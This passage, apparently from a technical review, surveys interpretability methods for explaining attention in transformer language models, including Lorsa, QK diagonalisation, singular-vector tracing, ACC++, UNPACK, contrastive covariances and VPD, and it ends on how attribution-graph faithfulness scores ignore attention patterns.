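In its first, more ambitious approach, the Anthropic team trained a wide attention layer, with many more heads than the original, to produce the same output from the same input. A penalty kept each new head simple, so that each would correspond to one attentional feature. Because the wide layer had its own QK circuits, the team could in principle use it to explain what information moves, where and why.

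The difficulty in designing the penalty is that some behaviours should be split up and others should not. Jermyn and colleagues settled on a penalty for each head of the form

(‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

where ‖W‖ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. If every nonzero singular value is 1, the nuclear norm equals the rank, and a small calculation shows how the penalty works.

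Two unrelated rules, such as predicting "mind" after "keep … in" and a similar rule about other words, each need a QK circuit and an OV circuit of rank 1. With β = 0.75, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 if each rule has its own head and (2 × 2)^0.75 ≈ 2.8 if one head implements both, so it favours separate heads.

Now suppose an induction head matches tokens along 10 directions and copies along 10 others. As a single head, its penalty is (10 × 10)^0.75 ≈ 32. Splitting it into rank-1 heads would take 100 of them, one for each combination of matching and copying directions, with a total penalty of 100, so the penalty is lower if the head stays whole. Setting β above 1/2 produces the first result, and setting it below 1 produces the second.

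The trained layers contained some heads that followed specific rules, such as "keep … in", and others that seemed to perform induction. But the results were always messy, and the team spent a good deal of time trying to find out why. Their best guess is that they never optimised the training properly. Large numbers of heads were hard to run efficiently, and the team had to choose among many loss functions and settings without a clear metric for comparing them. They still think the approach can probably work, but not easily, and they turned to simpler experiments on one aspect of attention at a time.

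### QK diagonalisation

One of those experiments dealt only with the attention pattern. QK diagonalisation passes a head's queries through one encoder and its keys through another, and pairs the features in advance. Query feature i interacts only with key feature i:

s(q, k) ≈ Σ_i a_i(q) b_i(k)

Here a_i(q) and b_i(k) are the activations of the two paired features. Each feature interacts only with the one it is paired with, so 100 active features on each side give at most 100 terms, instead of the 10,000 in QK attribution. Training applies a softmax to the summed scores and compares the result with the head's real attention pattern.

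The attention score of a head with 128 dimensions is already a sum of 128 products, one for each coordinate of the query and key. A useful decomposition needs far fewer terms, and even 100 would be too many. Jermyn and colleagues struggled to find a decomposition this short with rank-1 features, even at a normalised error of about 0.25.

Extra features beyond the thousand or so induction features contributed almost nothing. When the researchers decomposed a single head, most of the extra features were never active. When they decomposed all the heads in a layer together, many were active but cancelled out, half raising the scores and half lowering them. This puzzled the researchers because training penalised active features and these did nothing to reduce the error.

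The induction features were usually easy to interpret, and they often matched a group of related tokens rather than one exact token. Some matched surnames, others words for spatial directions, and others syllables inside words that start with C or K. The team suspected that rank-1 features were the problem and moved on to matched features of higher rank, which may fit better but are harder to interpret.

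### How Lorsa works

He et al. had more success with a similar design, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa). Like the attention replacement layer, Lorsa is a much wider attention layer trained on the original layer's inputs and outputs. But it fixes the size of every head in advance instead of using a penalty to find the right size, and it limits how many heads can be active. Its only loss is the mean squared error between its output and the original layer's. This leaves far less to tune, which may be part of why it trained successfully.

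Each Lorsa head reads along one direction, w_i, and writes along one direction, o_i:

z_i(q) = Σ_k A_g(q, k) w_iᵀ x_k

output(q) = Σ_i z_i(q) o_i, summed over the K heads with the largest z_i(q)

A_g is an attention pattern that Lorsa computes from its own query and key weights, and z_i(q) is the head's activation. Suppose a head gives three tokens attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and reads values of 5, 1 and 0 from them. Multiplying each weight by its reading gives contributions of 3, 0.3 and 0, which add up to an activation of 3.3. He et al. call this list of contributions the z pattern. It is easier to interpret than the attention pattern alone, because a token with a large weight but a reading near zero contributes almost nothing.

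Smaller QK circuits made the imitation much worse, so He and colleagues kept the circuits at the original heads' full size and made groups of Lorsa heads share query and key weights. In Pythia-160M, 64 Lorsa heads share one 64-dimensional QK circuit, which takes no more parameters than giving each head its own one-dimensional circuit. Performance also fell sharply when there were fewer separate QK circuits than original heads.

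| | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Separate QK circuits | Lorsa heads active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | 12 | about 6,000 | 96 | 64 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 32 | about 32,000 | 256 | 128 |

He and colleagues acknowledge that a group of Lorsa heads is almost the same as an ordinary attention head. An ordinary head writes along all of its output directions at every token, whereas a Lorsa group writes along only those in the top K. They trained Lorsa on every layer of both models, with 800 million tokens for each. Each Lorsa layer has eight times as many parameters as the layer it imitates.

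### How well Lorsa fits

In tests of different starting weights, He and colleagues found that Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in a layer's output unexplained. Its error was generally larger than that of an SAE trained on the same output, but the comparison is uneven because an SAE receives the output it reconstructs, while Lorsa has to predict that output from the layer's input. The two methods tended to fail on the same layers and tokens, and their errors pointed in related directions. He and colleagues suggest that both may be missing very rare features, or structure that isn't sparse and linear.

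They also tried giving Lorsa the original query and key weights:

| Query and key weights | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| **Random at the start, then trained** | 11.3% |
| **Original at the start, then trained** | 11.2% |
| **Original throughout** | 12.4% |

He et al. conclude that training finds something in the QK circuits that the original weights don't contain. This is a success, but it is also a reason for caution, because the original patterns are the ones that produced the layer's output. If Lorsa fits better with different patterns, they must suit its sparse format better. A single new pattern could combine work that the model spreads over several heads, or it could improve the fit without describing anything the model does.

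The loss doesn't compare attention patterns, so it can be the same for two heads that produce the same output with different patterns. For example, a head that attends to a token with a weight of 0.8 and reads a value of 1 there contributes 0.8. A head with a weight of 0.4 and a value of 2 contributes the same amount, as long as the rest of its attention goes to tokens where it reads a value of 0. Despite its problems, QK diagonalisation did train its features to match the real attention patterns.

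He and colleagues measured the interpretability of 100 Lorsa heads and 100 SAE features in each layer of Pythia-160M. GPT-4o wrote a description of each head or feature from eight examples and then predicted its behaviour on new text. It did this once for the tokens on which the head or feature was active and once for the earlier tokens that contributed to that activity. Lorsa did better in six of the 24 comparisons and the SAEs in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. Both scored lower in deeper layers.

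Lorsa heads seem about as easy to describe as SAE features. But the scores behind this comparison cover only what a head responds to and where it gets its information, not whether anyone can explain the QK circuit that determines where it attends.

### The heads Lorsa found

He et al. traced the OV and QK circuits of the Lorsa head that performs induction for "you". The OV circuit reads "you" and "your" features and raises the logit of "you". In the QK circuit, the main query features identify the current token, such as "thank", "with" or "do", and the main key features mark a "you" and identify the token before it. So when "thank" appears again after an earlier "thank you", the head attends to the earlier "you".

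They identified these query and key features by removing one feature at a time from one side of the QK circuit, recomputing the attention pattern and measuring how much it changed. Because they measured the change after the softmax, their ranking accounts for competition between tokens, unlike a ranking of score terms. But they ranked each feature by its largest change in a million tokens, so a feature could rank highly because of a single unusual sentence.

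Other Lorsa heads were narrower versions of known types. Some continued a sequence of numbers, some attended to the first token as a sink, and one suppressed the repetition of an earlier subject. Several each performed induction on one kind of content, such as last names, abbreviations or Italian text. The conference version by He and colleagues adds "subtoken induction heads", which match characters instead of whole tokens.

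In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found heads that move the numbers in a sum. On "36+62=", six of them bring information to the last token, three for each number:

| First number (36) | Second number (62) |
|---|---|
| between 27 and 43 | between 55 and 99 |
| ends in 4, 5 or 6 | between 38 and 63 |
| ends in 6, 7 or 8 | ends in 2 |

Only 36 satisfies all three conditions on the left, and only 62 does on the right. No single head copies the entire number. What a head responds to can also depend on the operation. For example, one head responds to a second number ending in 2 in addition, to a smaller number ending in 2 in subtraction, and to multiplication by 2 or 12.

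In another group of heads in Llama, every later token in a sentence attends to the words that set the sentence's topic, such as words about the presidency or alcohol addiction. He and colleagues hypothesize from reading the attention patterns that these heads keep the model on topic.

The paper's main text gives the earlier figure of 25% for Lorsa heads spread across several original heads, but the appendix gives a higher one. When the researchers counted how many original heads were needed to supply 90% of each Lorsa head, about half needed only one, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the rest needed more.

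### Why so many parts are never active

Most Lorsa heads never activate, and neither do most features in SAEs trained on attention outputs. This wastes much of the computation. He and colleagues found this inactivity odd because SAEs of the same size trained on MLP outputs or the residual stream have few dead features when properly set up.

A follow-up from the same team, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), proposes an explanation. A layer's attention output has as many coordinates as the residual stream, but it occupies a subspace with fewer dimensions. The project page of OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, a software library for training sparse dictionaries, describes this low-rank structure as "the key cause of dead features". (OpenMOSS is the group at Fudan University in Shanghai that developed Lorsa and, before that, the tracing method of Ge and colleagues.)

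This could happen under a top-K rule. A feature initialized in a random direction lies partly outside the subspace, so it responds only weakly to real outputs. Other features then fill the top K, and a feature that never enters the top K receives no training signal that could improve its direction.

The remedy, called Active Subspace Initialization, starts the features inside the subspace. For Lorsa, the procedure in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* divides the new heads equally among the original ones, so with 6,144 Lorsa heads and 12 original heads, each original head gets 512. It then runs text through the model, finds the directions that each original head reads, and starts that head's share of Lorsa heads along them. It sets the writing directions to match the reading directions, much as SAE training often starts with the encoder and decoder aligned.

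OpenMOSS's documentation page, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, now recommends both this and copying the original query and key weights into Lorsa before training. Lorsa then starts close to the computation it is supposed to explain, but training can still move it away because the loss is unchanged.

### Complete Replacement Models

In February 2026, OpenMOSS introduced Complete Replacement Models, which replace MLP layers with transcoders and attention layers with Lorsa. The announcement, "Bridging the Attention Gap", presents them as a way to trace complete circuits. In April, Lin and colleagues announced that Neuronpedia could generate the circuit graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. They illustrated the release with the familiar prompt about Dallas and Austin.

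He and colleagues had already tried the combination on a two-layer transformer. Using the tracing method of Ge and colleagues, they recovered the induction circuit, with Lorsa heads in place of ordinary attention heads. The model was too weak to show much else, and none of the graphs they found involved transcoder features. Their early attempts to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers in this way had failed outside the toy model.

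A Lorsa head suits an attribution graph because its activation becomes linear once its attention pattern is fixed. If a feature s at token k has activation a_s and writes along d_s, its direct contribution to Lorsa head i at token q is

a_s · A_g(q, k) · w_iᵀ d_s

This has the same form as an edge through one head in an ordinary frozen graph, but the influence now ends at an interpretable component in a known layer instead of passing through any number of unidentified heads to reach a distant feature.

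The frozen attention pattern then needs its own explanation. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs that show transcoder features as circles and Lorsa heads as triangles. Selecting a triangle shows the head's z pattern on other texts and its QK tracing results, which list the single features that contribute most to the head's attention and the most important pairs of query and key features. In a graph of the Aunt Sally type, one would therefore look for the role of the first "Aunt" in the lists for the Lorsa heads that copy "Sally".

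QK tracing resembles the QK attribution of Kamath and colleagues, but it splits the scores of Lorsa's learned QK circuits instead of the scores that the original model computed. These circuits only have to lead to the right output, so a pair of features can fully explain why a Lorsa head attended to "Sally" even if the original heads attended there for another reason. To rule this out, a researcher would have to change the same features in the original model and check that its heads respond as the graph implies.

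A trace also applies to every head that shares the same QK circuit. The Lorsa layers on Neuronpedia have about 16,000 heads each, of which 64 are active at a token. An example configuration for this model in OpenMOSS's documentation has 65,536 heads and 16 QK circuits, so 4,096 heads would share each circuit and attend to the same tokens with the same weights. QK tracing could explain why the whole group attends to a token, but the heads in the group would differ only in what they read and write there.

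"Complete" refers to the kinds of layer the model covers, but both Lorsa and the transcoders leave reconstruction errors. Kamath and colleagues abandoned similar graphs with attention-output SAEs because of such errors. Lorsa's errors tend to be larger, so the same problem could well arise here.

### Do one-dimensional outputs split behaviours that belong together?

Luger and colleagues point out in HeadVis that attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all describe a layer's output as a sum of single directions. They agree that this description can in principle handle both polysemantic heads and attention superposition. A head with three unrelated jobs writes in a different direction for each, and when three heads share a job, their outputs still add up to one direction.

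They object that some behaviours need many output directions. A copying head must be able to write any word, and a head that continues sequences must write "Tuesday" after "Monday" and "2" after "1". A method with one-dimensional outputs splits each of these behaviours into many parts, though each may be better understood as one. The heads that He and colleagues found look like examples of this splitting. "You", last names, abbreviations and Italian text each have a separate induction head, and a reader who saw only that list might miss the general rule behind them. The penalty for attention replacement layers was designed to avoid such splitting.

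He and colleagues describe the narrower heads as an advantage, because each is a cleaner version of a behaviour that an ordinary head mixes with others. That seems right for tracing a single prompt, since a node labelled "induction for 'you'" is more informative than one labelled "induction". But the narrower heads are less useful for understanding how the model behaves in general.

He et al. report that studying all the heads that share a QK circuit recovers the broad behaviour only some of the time. Heads in the same group often do related things, but some groups have no clear theme. For multi-token transcoders, Jermyn et al. instead suggest letting features move information along several dimensions, with a range of sizes.

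The two groups largely agree about QK circuits. Luger and colleagues object that Lorsa's learned QK circuits still have high rank, so they are as hard to interpret as those of ordinary heads. A year earlier, He and colleagues had conceded that Lorsa heads may not be independently understandable because they share these circuits. They hoped that low-dimensional circuits would become practical, but added that some behaviours, such as induction, may need many dimensions.

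Luger and colleagues propose trying these methods on a few early heads whose behaviour is already understood. The line-width head would be a good candidate. A successful decomposition should give separate parts for years, long words and newlines, and together those parts should reproduce the head's output.

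## Explaining attention from the model's own weights and activations

A trained substitute such as Lorsa can produce the right output while computing attention differently from the original heads. Several groups avoid this risk by decomposing the model's own query and key weights, or the vectors they produce. Most of their methods need no training. The exception is adversarial parameter decomposition, whose trained parts must sum to the original weights.

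### Singular directions of a head

QK attribution can produce 10,000 terms for one attention score, because any query feature can pair with any key feature. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) used directions that come already paired. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 matrices. For a head's QK matrix, this gives

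W_QK = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

s(q, k) = Σ_i σ_i (x_qᵀ u_i)(v_iᵀ x_k)

The query directions u_i are perpendicular to one another, and so are the key directions v_i. Each u_i interacts only with its own v_i, with strength σ_i. The QK matrices of GPT-2 small have rank 64, so each score has 64 terms.

This sum is exact for every head, but it helps only if a few terms account for most of it. To separate out the important terms, Franco and Crovella find the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less, treat it as noise, and keep the rest. For example, if the terms are 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the score is 13. The last four add up to −1, so the rule keeps 9 and 5.

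In GPT-2 small, the rule usually kept 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three. A previous-token head relied mainly on one direction, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, which makes sense because it has to compare everything that identifies a token. The rule also kept few terms when the model was run on ordinary text.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), Franco, Loughridge and Crovella argue that the short lists of terms aren't caused by a few large singular values in each QK matrix dominating every score. The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values, and the short lists disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random. In Pythia models, the short lists emerged during training. This suggests that the singular directions line up with features that the heads use. The match can't always be one to one,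 because a head with 64 perpendicular directions may need to recognise more than 64 things. Franco and Crovella expect such a head to represent a feature by a small combination of directions.

To trace a score back, they measure how much each earlier head wrote along the directions they kept. If an earlier head added a vector o at the query position, its contribution is

Σ_i √σ_i u_iᵀ o, summed over the kept directions

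The formula for the key position uses v_i instead of u_i. The square root splits each singular value equally between the two sides. Franco and Crovella keep the smallest group of earlier heads that supplies 70% of the total, then repeat the procedure for any of those heads that puts more than half its attention on one token.

They tried this on 256 prompts of the name-completion task from "Interpretability in the Wild", starting from three heads that copy the answer. The most frequent connections linked 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 heads in the original circuit that were reachable from those starting points. When they used the whole residual vector instead of the kept directions, the trace missed most of the known circuit.

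Franco and Crovella then removed only the traced part of a head's output. This barely changed the residual vector (cosine similarity with the original was generally above 0.999). For almost every connection they tested, the removal made the model worse at choosing the right name, and adding the same part a second time made it better. But removing some connections into one of the answer-copying heads lowered that head's attention and improved the answer. An explanation of where a head attends can therefore be right even if the head's effect on the output is unexpected.

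The 2024 method leaves out MLP layers and attention to the first token. It also follows only positive terms, although Franco and Crovella observed that large negative terms help determine when a head does not attend.

### Testing causes on the attention weight

In 2025, Franco and Crovella developed this approach into attention-causal communication (ACC), which looks for contributions whose removal would stop a head from attending to a token. ACC judged the effect of a removal with a linear stand-in for the softmax. It also chose the important directions separately from the components that wrote along them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, changed both of these in an improved version called ACC++, which works as follows:

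1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens, with one as the query and the other as the key.
2. Split the residual vector at the query position into the outputs of all earlier components, and project each output onto each of the head's singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate cause.
3. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight.
4. Remove them in that order, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.

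A second search does the same for the keys. It removes each candidate at every key position at once, because the keys compete with one another.

The ranking uses integrated gradients. Let c_i(k) be the amount that candidate i adds to the score at position k, and let A_t be the attention pattern when all the scores are multiplied by t. Leaving out the usual scaling constant, the candidate's credit for the weight on k is

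∫₀¹ A_t(q, k) [c_i(k) − Σ_j A_t(q, j) c_i(j)] dt

The term in square brackets compares what the candidate adds at k with what it adds on average across the positions, so a candidate that adds the same amount at every position gets no credit.

The threshold is between 1.5 and 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head attended to all tokens equally. On a prompt of 20 tokens, the higher setting gives a threshold of 0.125. A weight below the threshold shows that the head's attention depended on the removed candidates as a group, but not that each one was necessary, because Franco and colleagues compute the ranking once and don't search for the smallest possible set. The test also measures the attention weight, not the model's answer. In separate experiments on name completion, changing the signals that ACC++ selected affected the answer more than changing random ones did.

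ACC++ gives much smaller graphs than ACC. For name completion, the average number of connections fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma 2 (2B). In tests of name completion, choosing a later year, and choosing a pronoun of the right gender on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the smaller graphs agreed with previously published circuits about as well as ACC's did. So most of ACC's extra connections were probably spurious.

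### Different circuits for the same task

ACC++ needs only one forward pass and no contrasting prompt, so Franco and colleagues could trace a separate circuit for every prompt. They compared name-completion prompts that varied in the order of the two names and the wording of the sentence. They then grouped the circuits by how many connections and directions they shared.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each order of the names, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they tended to form many small groups that followed the wording. An average over all the prompts would have hidden these differences.

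The traces suggest that GPT-2 uses different signals depending on whether the answer is the first or second name in a pair. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, "Kelly". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the last token, and a head in layer 9 then attends to "Kelly" and copies it. When the answer is the first name, the same layer-9 head instead receives signals about repetition and sentence structure.

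This agrees with the findings of Ge and colleagues and of Kissane and colleagues, whose trained features in the same model also marked the second of two joined names. The agreement is good evidence for the mechanism, because ACC++ uses no trained dictionary that could have produced its result.

Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in a multilingual model, mGPT. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Many of the same heads took part in every language, but some of the signals they received were specific to one language. Circuits for closely related languages were more alike, but this result comes from only six language pairs.

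The method can also add detail to circuits that researchers know from frozen graphs. When Gemma 2 (2B) answers "Austin" to the prompt about the state containing Dallas, the ACC++ trace shows that an MLP layer writes a signal at the last token, and this signal makes a head in layer 18 attend to "Dallas". That head moves information about Austin to the last token. The trace stops at the MLP layer because ACC++ does not follow what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

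Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the 40 pairs of tokens, in context, that matched it best. A judge model then used only the description to tell matching examples from random ones. Its median accuracy was 70% for GPT-2 small, 65% for Pythia-160M and 60% for Gemma 2 (2B), where guessing would give about 50%. An earlier study using a similar procedure had reported 76% for SAE features. The judge did significantly better than chance on 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2, the largest of the three models.

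### Passing credit backward

UNPACK, the method in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), also traces a prompt from one forward pass, but without removing components to test which were needed. It starts with the logit of the answer and passes credit backward. At each head, it divides the credit among the attended positions according to what each supplied to the output. It then splits each position's credit into three equal parts, one each for the components that wrote the copied information, the query and the key.

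UNPACK splits credit equally among the query, key and value, so a component that only raised an attention score gets some credit, unlike in a frozen graph. But the equal split is a convention. For example, at the first token of a prompt, a head can attend only to that token, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the query and key contain. UNPACK would still assign them two thirds of the credit.

Chen and colleagues recovered several known connections for name completion in GPT-2 small and identified whether each ran through a query, a key or a value. The heads that suppress the repeated name ranked first among the inputs to the answer-copying heads' queries, but only tenth among the inputs to their keys. In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, a related score for how strongly a component affects later attention predicted the damage from cutting that influence, with rank correlations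 within layers between 0.72 and 0.86.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that credit is not the same as causal effect. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, including control prompts that repeated no name and so did not involve the task. Most components of the known circuit appeared much less often in the traces of these controls. Without the controls, the first-layer components would have looked like an important part of the circuit, and some tasks have no suitable control.

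### Comparing matching and non-matching keys

If a researcher already suspects what a head is matching, there is a more direct way to find it. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov, Viégas and Wattenberg start from a property, such as belonging to the category "fruit". They collect a head's query vectors together with two sets of keys. The keys in one set, k⁺, match the query on that property, and the keys in the other, k⁻, do not. Ideally, nothing else differs between the two sets. They then compute

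ΔC = average of q k⁺ᵀ − average of q k⁻ᵀ

Each entry of this matrix measures how one coordinate of the query varies with one coordinate of the key because of the match. Suppose the queries are (2, 1) and (2, −1), every matching key is (3, 5) and every non-matching key is (0, 5). The two averages are

| | Key coordinate 1 | Key coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching keys: query coordinate 1** | 6 | 10 |
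| **Matching keys: query coordinate 2** | 0 | 0 |
| **Non-matching keys: query coordinate 1** | 0 | 10 |
| **Non-matching keys: query coordinate 2** | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting removes the 10, which is unrelated to the match, and leaves the 6. The property therefore uses one direction on each side.

For real heads, the researchers apply SVD to ΔC. They estimate the rank of the property by counting the singular values needed to account for 99% of the matrix's squared size. The corresponding singular vectors give a small subspace of the queries and another of the keys. To test the subspaces, they swap only the parts of the keys at two positions that lie inside the key subspace. If the head's attention to these positions depends on that subspace, it should move from one to the other.

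In heads trained on an artificial task with two known properties, swapping both subspaces moved all the attention. But when a head had too few dimensions to represent both properties without overlap, it represented them in superposition, and the method no longer separated them cleanly.

Lee and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. One experiment used heads that pick out list items in a requested category. In Llama, each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, had a rank-1 subspace. Swapping the combined five-dimensional subspace moved much more attention than swapping a random subspace of the same size, but not all of the attention, so the heads must also use something else.

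The other experiment concerned binding. Each prompt described nine objects in nine lettered boxes and ended with a question about which box held one of them, such as the jam. Earlier work had found that models solve this partly by order (the jam was in the second pair, so the model retrieves the second box) and partly by the identity of the object. The researchers isolated order by comparing the box in the right place with the other boxes, and identity by comparing prompts that differed only in the name of the object.

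Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either subspace moved some attention to the new box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The order subspace also worked for objects the researchers had not used to find it, which suggests it represents position in the list rather than particular words.

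Lee and colleagues also use these subspaces to divide up the attention scores. They split each query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder, which splits every key's score in the same way. The remainder's contribution is the part of the score that order and identity leave unexplained. They plot it for an example prompt, where it is clearly visible, but report no average over prompts. If the two subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever property is separated first. They chose order because its subspace has fewer dimensions.

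The method's main restriction is that researchers have to name the property in advance. They can use it to confirm and measure a match, but it wouldn't have led them to the surprising check for a plausible banana color in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Splitting the weights into rank-1 pieces

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published in May 2026, needs no such guess. It decomposes the weights of the whole model, apart from the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. For each weight matrix,

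W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads from the direction V_c and writes to the direction U_c. Unlike singular vectors, these directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows. Δ is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces, and training keeps it small.

Many decompositions would satisfy this equation. To find a useful one, Bushnaq and colleagues require that only a few pieces matter at any token. A second network learns to predict the importance g of each piece at each token, from 0 to 1. They then multiply each piece by a number between g and 1, run the model with the altered weights, and penalise any change in its output. A piece with an importance of 1 stays unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can be removed completely, partly or not at all.

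The output should stay the same for every combination of these removals. Suppose one query piece adds 4 points to an attention score and another subtracts 4. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together could miss them. Removing only one shifts the score by 4. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training tests random ones and also searches for those that change the output most. This search is the "adversarial" part of the method. Two further penalties favour pieces that are unimportant at most tokens.

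In Bushnaq and colleagues' 67-million-parameter model, about 10,000 pieces remained in use after training, and on average 205 of them mattered at any one token. Using only the pieces that mattered at each token raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 21% on a geometric average. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute, so the selected pieces leave out much of what it learned later.

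The protection against damaging combinations is also limited. The worst combination found in 20 search steps changed the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.83, and the worst found in 160 steps changed it by 25. The researchers describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to the shorter search and not at all robust to the longer one, though they don't think it should necessarily be completely robust.

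### What the pieces do in attention layers

VPD can find computations that several heads share because it decomposes the query weights of all six heads in a layer as one matrix. A single query piece can therefore write into the queries of several heads. Leaving out Δ and rotary embeddings, the score in head h is

s_h(q, k) = Σ_c Σ_d (V_cᵀ x_q)(V_dᵀ x_k)(U_cʰ · U_dʰ)

Here c runs over the query pieces and d over the key pieces, and U_cʰ is the part of U_c that belongs to head h. As in QK attribution, the score is a sum over pairs, but here each pair consists of two pieces of the model's own weights. With 205 important pieces spread over 24 matrices, each matrix has about 8.5 at each token. A typical score would then have roughly 70 important pairs.

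Most pieces in the attention layers span several heads. Besides the query piece that controls attention to recent tokens, Bushnaq and colleagues describe pieces that move information from the previous syntactic boundary in a sentence. A third group helps distinguish phrases such as "there is a problem" from ones such as "it is clear that". In this group, a query piece in layer 1 is active on some forms of linking verbs such as "is" and interacts with two key pieces. With one, it detects "it" followed by such a verb. With the other, it detects mostly the same thing, and both interactions lead to similar OV circuits. So even with penalties that favour short descriptions, VPD can use two pairs of pieces where one might have been enough.

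Bushnaq and colleagues also built attribution graphs for two behaviours, closing brackets and choosing a possessive pronoun of the right gender. For each behaviour, they first pruned the model by optimising the importance of the pieces again for that behaviour alone. Pruning runs the model with altered weights, so the softmax responds to the changes. A query or key piece can therefore be kept even if its only role is to change where a head attends.

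The edges of these graphs are gradient attributions, which are generally unreliable when attention patterns are frozen or saturated. The ablations are therefore better evidence than the edge weights of which pieces determined where a head attended. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish between explaining an attribution graph and explaining the model's computation.

### Training cost, readability and scale

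| Method | Training | Parts | How readable they are | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Singular-vector tracing** | none | a few directions per score | examined for one head | GPT-2 small |
| **ACC++** | none | one component writing along one direction | 31–63% of signals have a description that beats chance | Gemma 2 (2B) |
| **UNPACK** | none | whole heads and MLP layers | parts have no labels of their own | Pythia-6.9B |
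| **Contrastive covariances** | none, but 2,000–3,000 prompts per experiment | a subspace for each chosen property | label known in advance | Llama 3.1-8B |
| **VPD** | pieces for every layer, plus a network that rates them | rank-1 pieces of the weights | about as readable as transcoder features | 67 million parameters |

VPD is the only one of these methods that produces a reusable set of parts for the whole model, and the only one that requires a large training run, with repeated searches for damaging ablations. The model in this test was about 120 times smaller than the Llama model. A researcher who wants to know why a larger model attended to an unexpected token could use ACC++ right away, but may well get signals that nobody can describe.

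The binding results also point to a possible weakness of ACC++. Most of its signals use a single singular direction, whereas matching an object's identity took nine or ten dimensions in Llama. ACC++ would have to list such a match as several signals. It also stops removing candidates once the attention weight falls below the threshold, so it might list only some of those signals. Running both methods on the same binding heads would show how much of a match ACC++ finds.

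## How leaving out attention affects faithfulness

A circuit explanation can reproduce a model's output, predict the effect of changing part of the model, and include the step that determined the answer. An explanation may do one of these without the others, and freezing attention affects each differently.

A local replacement model with frozen attention still matches the original model's output, because it is built to do so. The outputs match even on the Aunt Sally prompt, where the attribution graph misses the mechanism. Researchers therefore judge attribution graphs by other measures, but most of these don't account for attention patterns either.

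### The replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for how much of a graph consists of features and how much of error nodes. Both start by turning each edge into a share of everything that enters its target:

share(u → v) = |edge(u → v)| / Σ_w |edge(w → v)|

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A node's influence, I(u), is the total strength of all paths from that node to the answer's logit, and the logit's own influence is set to 1. The scores are then

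Replacement = Σ I(e), summed over the prompt's tokens

Completeness = Σ I(v) f(v) / Σ I(v), summed over the features and the logit

where f(v) is the share of v's input that does not come from error nodes.

Suppose a logit gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the share of the influence that can be traced back to the prompt. The completeness score is higher, at (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8 = 0.67, because it gives partial credit to nodes that the features mostly explain.

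Neither formula has a term for the QK circuit. An error node represents the difference between an MLP layer's output and the features' reconstruction of it. Attention has no error nodes because the graph uses the recorded attention pattern rather than a reconstruction. The pattern isn't a feature either, and enters the graph only as a constant in the edge weights.

In the earlier example of a head with attention scores of 3 and 1, a content feature had an edge of 8.8 to the answer. A matching feature had no edge, although removing it would have lowered the answer's logit by 3.8. If the content feature is the logit's only input and gets all its own input from a token, both of the graph's scores are 1, the maximum. They would stay at 1 if an error node supplied all of the matching feature's input, or if the matching feature were deleted from the graph, because a feature with no influence has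 no weight in either sum.

The scores can be independent of how strongly a head attended. If all of a feature's input comes from one position through one head, every incoming edge contains the same attention weight A(q, k) as a factor, which cancels when the edges are converted to shares of their total. An attention weight of 0.05 therefore gives the same scores as one of 0.9.

### What current scores measure

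Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, published scores in November 2026 for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. They compared four ways of deciding which features of a cross-layer transcoder are active. Their own method keeps the 360 strongest features for each token across all layers, while Per-Layer TopK keeps the 10 strongest in every layer. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold, and BatchTopK selects features across a whole batch during training and switches to thresholds afterwards. The scores are averages over the same 100 prompts:

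| | Active features per token | MLP output unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cross-Layer TopK** | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
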